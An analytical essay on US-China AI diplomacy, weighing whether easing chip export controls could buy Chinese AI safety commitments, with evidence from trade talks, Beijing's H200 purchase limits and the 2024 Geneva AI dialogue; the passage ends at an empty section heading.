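Mallaby wouldn't lift the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin with all of them in place. In May he called easing them a possible "sweetener", and in June he spoke of trading off only "a little bit". He also wants American officials to keep talking if the Chinese insist on discussing chips. Nvidia wants to sell to China partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on its products, but Mallaby told Kurtz-Phelan that he disagrees with the company about that.

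He hasn't said which chips he would offer, and the choice makes a big difference. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) quotes an analysis of the H200 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The analysis found that Huawei doesn't plan to match the chip until the end of 2027 at the earliest. With enough H200s, Chinese labs could build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, at a cost roughly 50 percent higher. Sales on that scale would ease the controls by much more than a little bit. The Trump administration has already made H200 sales possible without asking for any safety commitment, so an offer might have to include something stronger to impress Beijing.

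### McGuire's reply

McGuire said in the debate that Biden's officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea. They thought it would be far riskier than a large American lead, which they believed they could get, and they didn't expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. McGuire said that while in government he saw how actively China was working against the United States in cyberspace and intelligence.

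Mallaby answered with the example of climate change. American politicians used to say there was no point in cutting emissions because China would never cut its own, yet China went on to build and export huge numbers of solar panels and electric cars. McGuire replied that China was also burning more coal every year. Both have a point, and the example suggests that Beijing is likely to keep promises that serve its own interests. China moved towards clean energy partly because it wanted to depend less on imported fuel, and it kept burning coal because it wanted as much energy as possible.

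McGuire also disputes that the controls have failed. He wasn't surprised that DeepSeek built a good model in early 2025, because developers could still do that with relatively few chips. He expects the chip shortage to hurt China more over time. He estimated that Huawei would make at most about 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. He also said Nvidia's best chip was about five times as good as Huawei's and, going by Huawei's own plans, would be 17 times as good in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute at home to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

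If McGuire is right, Washington would be giving up the controls just as they started to work properly. The chip figures are fairly persuasive, and the Institute for Progress similarly estimated Chinese production in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of American production. But McGuire also expects Chinese models to fall further behind, and estimates of their lag don't yet show this. The Asia Society thinks the gap has been shrinking.

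McGuire's other objection would apply even if the controls had very little effect. He thinks Beijing has its own reasons to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, so Washington shouldn't have to ease them to get Beijing's cooperation.

### Why a package can work when separate deals fail

Research on international negotiations helps explain when trading eased controls for safety commitments would make sense. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known proposals for linking issues came from governments trying to use their power on one issue to get their way on another. For example, Richard Nixon got Japan to accept an unwelcome textile agreement by linking it to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. But Tollison and Willett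 used the economics of exchange to argue that linkage can also help both sides. If two governments care about different things, each can trade something it values less for something it values more.

A package is worthwhile if each side gains more from what it receives than it loses from what it gives. In a hypothetical example, Washington would lose 4 units of value by easing the controls and gain 6 from Chinese safety commitments, while Beijing would lose 3 by making those commitments and gain 5 from the eased controls. Each side would be better off by 2.

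| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Easing alone | −4 | +5 |
| Commitments alone | +6 | −3 |
| Both together | −4 + 6 = +2 | +5 − 3 = +2 |
| Both together, if easing brings Beijing only 2 | −4 + 6 = +2 | +2 − 3 = −1 |

If Washington and Beijing negotiate over chip controls and safety commitments separately, Washington refuses to ease the controls because it would lose 4, and Beijing refuses to make the commitments because it would lose 3. If they negotiate over both together, each gains 2 overall.

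Now suppose Chinese chips have improved and easing is worth only 2 to Beijing. The package would leave Beijing 1 worse off, so it would refuse, even though Washington would still gain 2. Washington could try to rescue the deal by asking for less, or by adding something else, such as a tariff cut that left Washington less than 2 worse off and Beijing more than 1 better off. But easing the chip controls would no longer be enough by itself to secure the original commitments.

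Linking issues can also prevent a deal that two governments would otherwise have made. Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or enlarge the "zone of possible agreement", the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy it. Suppose that swapping methods for testing AI would bring each government 1 unit of benefit, so both would agree to the swap on its own. If Beijing then insisted that any agreement include easing chip controls, Washington would gain 1 from the swap but lose 4 from the easing, and it would reject both. People who want modest technical talks therefore have a good reason to keep chips out of them.

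Evidence that linkage works in practice is limited. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, wrote that scholars widely believed it helped governments reach agreements, but that nobody had shown this directly beyond a few case studies. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999, and found that linking agriculture to other issues helped overcome domestic opposition to opening markets. But she also argued that international institutions made the links more credible, and the United States and China have no comparable institution for trading eased chip controls for AI safety commitments.

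### Whether the numbers could work for chips

Much of the disagreement between Mallaby and McGuire is about how much Washington would lose by easing controls and how much it would gain from an agreement. Mallaby thinks it would lose little, since China is only months behind, and that an agreement on open-weight models would be enormously valuable. McGuire thinks it would lose a great deal, and that a promise Beijing might break isn't worth much.

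Beijing values the chips largely because they would make Chinese AI stronger, which is exactly what Washington wants to prevent. So an offer that is more attractive to Beijing will usually be worse for Washington. This is a problem for Mallaby's argument, because the more completely the controls have failed, the less Beijing should be willing to concede to get rid of them. His argument needs the controls to hurt China enough that Beijing would make real concessions for relief, but to help the United States so little that Washington could ease them without losing much.

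China might accept safety commitments in exchange for eased controls. Chinese companies might pay well for chips that were cheaper or easier to use than their own, even if they could manage without them. Beijing might also value an end to what it regards as hostile treatment, which would be a smaller concession for Washington than handing over a lot of compute. But the deal depends on how badly China still wants American chips, and Mallaby offers little evidence about that.

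Beijing might also give up less than in the example. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute cites reports that China is considering tighter controls on exports of its own most advanced models. The chief executive of a Chinese AI company told Mallaby that it was unclear how much longer the company could keep its models open-weight. If Beijing decides to restrict these models for its own reasons, Washington won't need to offer chips in exchange.

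The Wire China put a version of this to Mallaby. He replied that China might restrict a dangerous model at home but let its companies release it abroad, where it would destabilise Western networks. An agreement could rule that out. But if the reports Jamison cites are accurate, Beijing may be about to restrict foreigners' access itself, which would deal with much of the problem without an agreement. For now, Washington still has something to ask for. Beijing had not restricted access when Zhipu released GLM-5.2, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, has published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that reportedly beat its closed rivals on a major coding test, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*.

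### Looser controls without a deal

Some critics of the controls agree with much of Mallaby's complaint but don't propose his trade. In February 2026, Mark MacCarthy argued in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* that the Trump administration might be right to loosen the controls on advanced chips. He began by asking, as Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman had in *Foreign Affairs*, whether AI was speeding towards superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at every mental task) or would level off for a long time.

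MacCarthy thought that if superintelligence were only a few years away, and only the United States had the chips for it, holding China back might give it a permanent advantage over China. If superintelligence were further off, the controls would mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese firms take their place. He believed progress had stalled, with modest gains on some tests but no dramatic breakthroughs. He also pointed out that Zhipu had built GLM-5, an earlier model with strong coding abilities, entirely on Chinese chips.

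His claim about progress soon looked wrong. Anthropic announced Mythos less than two months later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026, put GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, at about three and a half hours. By May, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" put an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, which is about as much as METR's tests can reliably measure. These results don't look like a plateau, though they don't show that superintelligence is close, and a model that does well on tests may do worse in an ordinary office.

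The commercial argument could still be right, because American companies lose sales whether or not AI is improving quickly. But it supports easing the controls regardless of what China does about safety. If looser controls are good for the United States anyway, Washington has no reason to wait for a Chinese promise, and once it has loosened them it has less to offer. MacCarthy also co-wrote the later article with Schonander that rejects trading stronger chips for restraint on open models.

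Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) comes closer to challenging the trade itself. It argues that American policy relies too much on hardware. Smugglers get around the controls, allegedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and developers can improve their models with better algorithms as well as more compute. DeepSeek, for instance, used memory more efficiently and trained on synthetic (computer-generated) data. Countries can also benefit from smaller models that don't need the best chips.

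All this would mean that Washington gives up less by easing controls, but also that Beijing gains less. In the invented example, both the 4 and the 5 would fall, and if the 5 fell below 3, there would be no deal however little Washington gave up. The argument has limits, though, because Chatham House accepts that the controls do restrict the compute available to Chinese companies, and a company can use better algorithms and more chips at the same time.

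Chatham House wants the United States and its partners to add further layers of control, and doesn't suggest trading the existing controls for anything. The new layers would include limits on the compute available for training powerful models, checks on who uses the models through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask them to do. The limits on compute would still depend on controlling hardware. The restrictions on users would work only while a company kept the model on its own servers, so they wouldn't help with the downloaded models that worry Mallaby most.

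## What China has asked for, and how much it still wants American chips

Mallaby's trade depends on Beijing wanting looser controls enough to make promises in return. Beijing seemed to want them that much while Biden was president. Xi regularly brought up the controls in their talks, and Chinese ministries condemned new rounds as they came. But after Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in December 2025, Chinese officials spent the first half of 2026 keeping Chinese companies from buying it.

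### Beijing's case against the controls

China set out its general position in October 2023 in its foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The initiative says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. The text doesn't name the United States, but Washington had tightened its chip rules the same week, and Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported the two events together.

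The initiative also contains several things that American officials would want from a safety agreement. China supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control, and cooperating to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it. China attached no condition about chips to any of these. It also asked for AI technologies to be publicly available on open-source terms, so Mallaby's ban on publishing the most powerful models would conflict with official Chinese policy as well as the practices of Chinese companies.

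Xi was more direct at Woodside a month later. According to the Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), he said that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", and that stifling China's technological progress deprived its people of their right to development. He asked for "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. In a phone call with Biden in April 2024, according to China Daily's *Xi, Biden hold phone talks* (2024), Xi said that American measures to suppress China's trade and technology were "not 'de-risking,' but creating risks". Western governments use "de-risking" to mean reducing their dependence on China without cutting ties. China is in effect complaining that the United States treats Chinese progress as a danger while asking for China's help with dangers the two countries share.

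China's commerce ministry has objected to individual US rules. In May 2025 the US government issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. The ministry called the guidance discriminatory and warned that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. That September the US extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025) reports that the ministry called this another case of "overstretching the concept of national security".

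The complaint about national security, like Teter's legal objection, is stronger against rules aimed at companies, such as the subsidiaries rule, than against the limits on the best AI chips. The controls discriminate against China by design, but China has also singled out the United States, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to it alone in December 2024. The ban was retaliation for Biden's widening of chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

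### Whether Beijing made easing a condition

The Woodside readout is good evidence that Beijing didn't make easing the controls a condition for talking about AI. It includes both Xi's complaint about the controls and his agreement with Biden to hold government talks on AI. When those talks took place in Geneva the following May, the Chinese side protested American restrictions, expressing "a firm stance" on them, but Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) doesn't mention a condition.

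Former Biden officials have described a stronger demand, saying that the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to Washington unwinding the controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), an article first published by the South China Morning Post. Both accounts could be accurate, since diplomats can set conditions in private that their government doesn't announce. But even in the American account, China wanted the controls eased in return for progress, and it attended the meeting although they hadn't been.

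Chinese scholars have described a looser connection between the controls and the talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in their AI dialogue. It predicts gradual, technical consultations about the controls, with no sweeping relaxation. On this view, Washington could keep most of the controls and still have a useful dialogue, but each new restriction would reduce Beijing's trust in Washington.

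### What Beijing asked for in the trade talks

The 2025 trade talks are a better guide to what China wanted, because the two governments were openly bargaining. In August, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* (Hashim, 2025) cited reports that China was pushing Washington to remove its controls on the advanced memory chips needed to make AI chips. Huawei uses this high-bandwidth memory in its processors, which compete with Nvidia's. The request fits a government that cares more about building its own chips than about buying American ones, though China may have asked for other things that the reports didn't mention.

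China didn't get the memory controls lifted, but it did get a pause in new restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes how China answered the subsidiaries rule with sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025, and how both governments then shelved their measures under a truce. Trump and Xi reached the truce in Busan, South Korea. Paul Triolo, the adviser who criticised Anthropic's memo, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese officials regard any new controls as a violation of the truce.

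Beijing therefore believes it already has a standstill, which it got in exchange for concessions on minerals. That makes it harder to offer China a standstill in return for safety commitments. To accept that trade, Beijing would have to believe that its control of rare earths no longer protected it, or that Washington was offering a firmer promise than the one it made at Busan.

### The summit in September 2026

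After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry listed eight results. One was a dialogue on AI risks, but the list didn't mention export controls. The weekend before the visit, Vice-Premier He Lifeng had discussed AI with Scott Bessent in New York. According to The Korea Times, US trade representative Jamieson Greer, who was there, said the controls didn't come up.

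China could easily have raised the chip controls in New York, since the same negotiators were also dealing with tariffs in that round of talks. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese delegation had complained about chips in Geneva, even though that was a separate meeting about AI.

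Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks Beijing has become more confident that China can make its own chips. He found the silence strange because Xi had regularly complained to Biden. Triolo agrees that Beijing is probably pleased with its chip industry's progress, but thinks neither government would admit to movement on the controls, because critics at home would call it a concession. He expects Beijing sought assurances against new restrictions.

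A readout is a poor guide to what people said at a meeting. According to Fudan University, Trump told reporters after the Beijing summit in May that the chip controls "didn't come up", then that they did and that "something could happen on that". The September list shows that Beijing had stopped making a public demand, but it may still have wanted the controls eased, and it clearly didn't want more of them.

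### Why Beijing limited purchases of the H200

In early January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told companies to stop ordering the H200 while it decided on import conditions. Officials considered requiring buyers to also buy a set share of Chinese chips. The following week they told some companies they would approve purchases only when "necessary", such as for university laboratories, but didn't define the word. Alibaba and ByteDance had each been ready to order more than 200,000 H200s, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

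By May Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why. The total for all companies might be under 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of the stronger Blackwell chips.

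In August, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had since received 10,000 H200 chips each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). That was at most a twentieth of what ByteDance had been ready to order. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase, and most of the chips covered by each company's American licence must stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

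Trump's explanation was that the Chinese "want to develop their own", and there is plenty of evidence for it. Self-reliance in technology is central to China's current five-year plan. Officials worried that a flood of American processors would hold back the domestic industry, led by Huawei and Cambricon. Those companies need revenue from customers to improve their products, and they would struggle to win those customers in a free market. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written after Washington cleared sales of the H20 in 2025, explains that developers find Nvidia's CUDA software far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the H20 decision was meant to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and Beijing understandably took the remark seriously.

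Beijing also has reason to distrust the supply of American chips. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, so a Chinese company planning a data centre around the chip would have had to change its plans twice. The Fudan scholars write that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply that it considers unstable or insecure. They also object to the American conditions for H200 sales. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. They argue that Trump mistook effect for cause, because his own conditions made the chips unattractive.

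The conditions probably deterred Beijing, but they can't be the whole explanation. If officials had worried only about backdoors, they would have had no reason to consider making buyers purchase Chinese chips too. They also seem to have had another way to address the security problem. Under the plan reported in January, private companies could use the H200 commercially, but the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure could not.

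The Trump administration justified selling the H20 by saying that Nvidia should be able to compete with whatever Huawei could make. Rhodium Group argues that under this policy, better Huawei chips give Washington a reason to allow better Nvidia chips. By supporting Huawei, Beijing therefore gets better domestic chips and can hope for more American ones later without promising anything about safety in return.

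### How short of chips China is

Chinese developers have complained about the controls for years. According to Hashim, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In July 2026 Chinese labs were still short of computing power, as were American labs. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing had let in some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

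Beijing wants DeepSeek to use Chinese chips, but those are scarce too. According to an unconfirmed leaked transcript that James describes, the company wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and received 16,000.

McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. China looks almost self-sufficient when measured by its suppliers' share of the home market. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, with Chinese suppliers taking nearly all the rest.

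Both figures can be true, because TrendForce measures who supplies the Chinese market and McGuire measures how much compute each country's companies produce. Suppose American firms produce 100 units of compute and Chinese firms produce 2. If those 2 units made up 79 percent of what customers in China bought, the whole Chinese market would be about 2.5 units. Chinese suppliers would dominate a market that was tiny by American standards. The real comparison is less exact, because TrendForce may not be counting compute, and Chinese companies also use older American chips and rent others abroad.

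The TrendForce projection is good evidence that Beijing's policy is working as intended, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies have as many chips as they need. A government can also raise its industry's market share by blocking imports. If Beijing had refused every H200, the Chinese share would have been slightly higher and Chinese labs would have had less compute.

Even Chinese companies' market share is uncertain. Fudan University says they made just over 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, whereas TrendForce's figures imply about 66 percent of the server market that year. The two figures may cover different products, but the gap is large. Estimates of production vary even more. In mid-2025 US government sources thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, while other estimates exceeded 700,000, according to Rhodium Group.

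Part of that difference came from TSMC. Huawei had illicitly obtained the main processor component from the Taiwanese company through two little-known Chinese firms, so some of its "domestic" chips contained foreign parts. By then Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwells that year. Even on the higher estimate, Huawei's annual total would have been about a fifth of that, and its chips were less powerful.

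Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones range from the Asia Society's two to three months to McGuire's eight, depending on which models and tests people compare. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind".

Stanford University's AI Index, which Fudan University cites, found that the best American model scored 2.7 percent higher than the best Chinese one on Arena in March 2026. Arena asks people to compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and turns their votes into a rating similar to those used in chess. If the American model's rating were 1,500, it would lead by about 40 points, and under the usual chess formula people would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small lead, but Arena measures which answers people like, and the gap could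 be much larger on difficult research or cyberattacks.

A small gap between Chinese and American models also doesn't prove that China can manage without American chips. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips it could no longer legally buy, and other Chinese developers have rented chips abroad or trained their models on the answers of American ones. A company also needs far more compute to serve a good model to millions of customers than to get it onto a leaderboard. A 2025 Economist report that Hashim quotes identified the chips for running finished models as the bottleneck for China's AI industry.

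The evidence that China is short of chips is stronger than the evidence that it is self-sufficient, so Chinese companies would probably buy a lot more American chips if they could. But the government would have to sign any safety agreement, and in 2026 it chose to accept some of the shortage to help its own chip industry.

### The November rule and the chipmaking tools

Beijing objected much more strongly to losing access its companies already had. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American compute in overseas data centres, VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports. The next day China's foreign ministry called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.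 The commerce ministry said the rule went against the consensus between Trump and Xi, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports. The ministry also asked Washington to return to settling differences through consultation.

Beijing protests against most new controls, so its strong language alone doesn't show how much the November rule hurt. But there is good reason to think it did, because it threatened the renting of chips abroad, the one way of using American chips that suited both Chinese companies and the state. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia gets the compute without taking a sale in China away from Huawei. Beijing's own rules seem to have favoured this arrangement, if most of the licensed H200s did have to stay outside the mainland.

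Still, China's response was restrained. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the announcement, and the Chinese readout didn't mention AI chips. Xi said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). On 24 November the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, although it could have let the ban return that week.

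NDTV reports that Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks Beijing's priority is to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is its best hope of doing so. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the summit wouldn't change America's decision to compete with China and warned his compatriots against "excessive illusions".

The new rule could still affect the safety talks. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the disagreement over hardware might affect the first Super Intelligence Dialogue. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that such talks had probably become less likely, but she blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and the infighting it had exposed in Washington. She said Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to", which is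 a different problem from Beijing refusing to talk until it gets chips.

The controls that worry China most may be the ones on chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group explains that Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make its processors, and that SMIC has relied on ASML and Tokyo Electron to service its machines. For now, then, Beijing's confidence in its own chips depends partly on foreign machines. China is also trying to change this. Companies building chip factories there must now show that they use a minimum share of Chinese equipment, The Decoder reports.

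The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would push Japan and the Netherlands to adopt stricter American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. The limits would cover ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The bill is now part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which gives it a better chance of becoming law. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that these limits were likely to be "a pretty big red line for China".

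Beijing can turn away H200s because it expects Huawei to make comparable chips in a few years. That requires chipmaking tools, so Beijing would probably value a promise not to tighten controls on those tools more than another shipment of Nvidia chips. Washington would also find that promise harder to give, because the tool controls do the most to keep China from making its own advanced chips.

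## Did refusing to discuss the controls make the talks fail?

The idea that Washington's refusal to discuss the controls made the AI risk talks fail doesn't fit the details very well. It comes mostly from a single meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions that the Americans had already said they wouldn't negotiate over. The meeting ended without a joint statement. The two governments later planned a second meeting, but it didn't take place while Biden was president.

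### What Washington ruled out

Before the talks, a senior American official told reporters that technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", according to Han's South China Morning Post article, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. This ruled out bargaining over the policies, but not necessarily discussing them. The same official said Washington was open to starting a channel to discuss "these issues", in Han's paraphrase, which could mean technology protection or AI risks in general. The Chinese delegation raised the restrictions in Geneva, and both governments still called the meeting constructive.

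The official also ruled out using the talks to promote any technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced AI. This may have disappointed Beijing as much as the position on chips did. Han quotes a note in which the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, said that Beijing would prefer to talk about developing AI cooperatively, while Washington mainly wanted to talk about managing high-risk models. Even if the Americans had agreed to discuss chips, they would still have turned down what the Institute thought China most wanted from the talks.

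The talks also had modest aims. The official expected no "particular deliverables", only an exchange of views on technical risks and on what each side meant by "risk" and "safety". There is no sign that the American delegation brought a proposal for a Chinese safety commitment, so even with permission to offer chips, it would have had nothing specific to trade them for.

By this modest standard, the meeting did roughly what the Americans said it would. A second official told reporters that other countries would find American ideas about AI safety more credible if they saw Washington "engaging seriously" with China. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought Beijing wanted to learn from such discussions, gain influence through them and look like a responsible power. Both governments could get these benefits just by attending, so if the talks failed, it was because they produced nothing lasting.

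### Experts and diplomats

McGuire attributes the disappointment partly to who attended. He says the US sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls.

The White House readout lists six Chinese bodies. Two, the foreign ministry and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, deal with foreign affairs. The other four are the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and had helped write the country's rules on generative AI. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

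McGuire's description fits the leaders of the delegations better than the delegations as a whole. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The American leaders were technology policy specialists. Tarun Chhabra was responsible for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology.

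Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, drew a similar conclusion from Yang's role. The foreign ministry has an arms control department that negotiates on global AI governance, but Beijing put the department for relations with America in charge. In its view, China saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with the United States, as it had seen climate talks, with AI safety second. Washington saw it as a specialist discussion of AI risks.

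We can't tell from the list how much technical knowledge either side had. A science ministry can send an administrator. The Commerce Department contains both the bureau that writes the chip controls and the institute that tests AI models, and the White House didn't say which sent people. A mismatch in knowledge might explain why the discussion stayed general, but not why there was no second meeting, since Beijing could have sent different people to it.

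### The two readouts

Most published accounts from people who were in the room are American, so the Chinese readout is an important check on them. The foreign ministry posted it on WeChat, and Geopolitechs published the Chinese text with a translation. The two governments described the meeting as follows:

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
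| Main subjects | Each government's approach to AI safety and managing risk | The risks of AI, global governance and each side's other concerns |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Global rules | Keep building a global consensus | The United Nations should play the leading role |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco |

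The American text reported the accusation that China had misused AI, the Chinese text reported China's own objection, and neither mentioned the other side's complaint. The Associated Press reported both and noted that the White House hadn't explained what misuse it meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Geopolitechs guessed that the White House meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and that, in an election year, officials wanted American voters to know they had raised these issues.

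Han reports that the Americans had planned to criticise China's use of AI in its armed forces and security services, which makes it harder to blame the atmosphere on China's complaint alone. Both sides came to discuss shared dangers, but each used part of the meeting to object to what the other was doing.

China's complaint also went beyond chips. In August 2023 Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, and more restrictions seemed to be on the way. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore university's school of international studies, cited a Reuters report that Washington might extend export controls to AI models. Others had proposed limits on cloud computing. The commentary read the Chinese statement as clearly referring to export controls, which is probably right, but an offer to sell a few more chips would have answered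 only part of China's complaint. Beijing might have been more interested in an agreement to add no new restrictions.

### Why there was no second meeting

Geopolitechs called the Geneva meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still expected another round, because both sides said in their readouts that they should keep talking. It later reported that the governments had agreed to hold one. This suggests that the refusal did not end the talks, since the Chinese government was willing to meet again after hearing that the controls were not negotiable and complaining about them to the Americans in person.

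Agreeing to another meeting takes little effort, and a government that had lost interest might do it out of politeness. It isn't clear why the second round never took place. The American election is a likely explanation, at least for why the dialogue stayed dormant for so long. Biden gave up his campaign in July 2024, Trump won in November, and officials on both sides had less and less reason to work on a dialogue that the next president might drop. RSIS had warned a week after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

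Trump's return did delay the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, many people expected him to restart a dialogue on AI safety, but his administration was lukewarm about it. Its negotiations with China over AI were mostly about chips and compute.

In 2025 Washington bargained over export controls, which it had refused to do in Geneva. It traded access to chip-design software for rare earth magnets. The safety talks still didn't restart, so being willing to discuss the controls wasn't enough to produce a safety dialogue when the American government had little interest in one. But the 2025 deal doesn't test Mallaby's proposal, because Washington was asking for rare earths rather than safety commitments.

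The two sides also worried about different things. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of several discussions between American and Chinese experts in 2024. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as people using AI to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most of the Chinese experts were more concerned about China's right to develop AI and how far American sanctions would go. Some of them thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI content, use legal training data and carry out safety evaluations. The United States had no equivalent law, and its next president might cancel Biden's executive order on AI.

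The author's views suggest there was little urgency. He thought governments might need concrete research to prove that such extreme risks existed, and that strict rules might have to wait for a strong consensus or a disaster like Chernobyl. One analyst can't speak for Beijing, but his account matches many Americans' complaint that Chinese officials weren't very interested in extreme risks at the time.

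This disagreement probably did more than the seating plan to keep the discussion in Geneva general, but it is partly connected to the controls. If Chinese experts considered American sanctions one of the main problems in AI policy, then by refusing to negotiate over them, the US would have seemed to be refusing to discuss what mattered most. Former Biden officials say that China wanted the controls eased in return for progress on safety, and they may well be right. The refusal could therefore have made the talks less productive without being the reason they lapsed.

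### The talks that Beijing did suspend

In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States. Its foreign ministry said publicly that it did so because Washington had kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

The suspension shows that Beijing was willing to stop talks even on nuclear weapons because of a dispute over something else. That weakens the argument that AI safety is too important for China to use in this way. RSIS had written in May that the two countries couldn't fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relationship.

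But China did this over Taiwan, which it considers part of its territory, and it did not publicly suspend the AI talks over chips. If China ends a dialogue to punish the US, it has good reason to say so, because the punishment works better when the US knows what it is for. The lack of such an announcement about the AI talks is some evidence that China hadn't made chips a condition for continuing them. The evidence would be stronger if a second round had been scheduled and China could have cancelled it.

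### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

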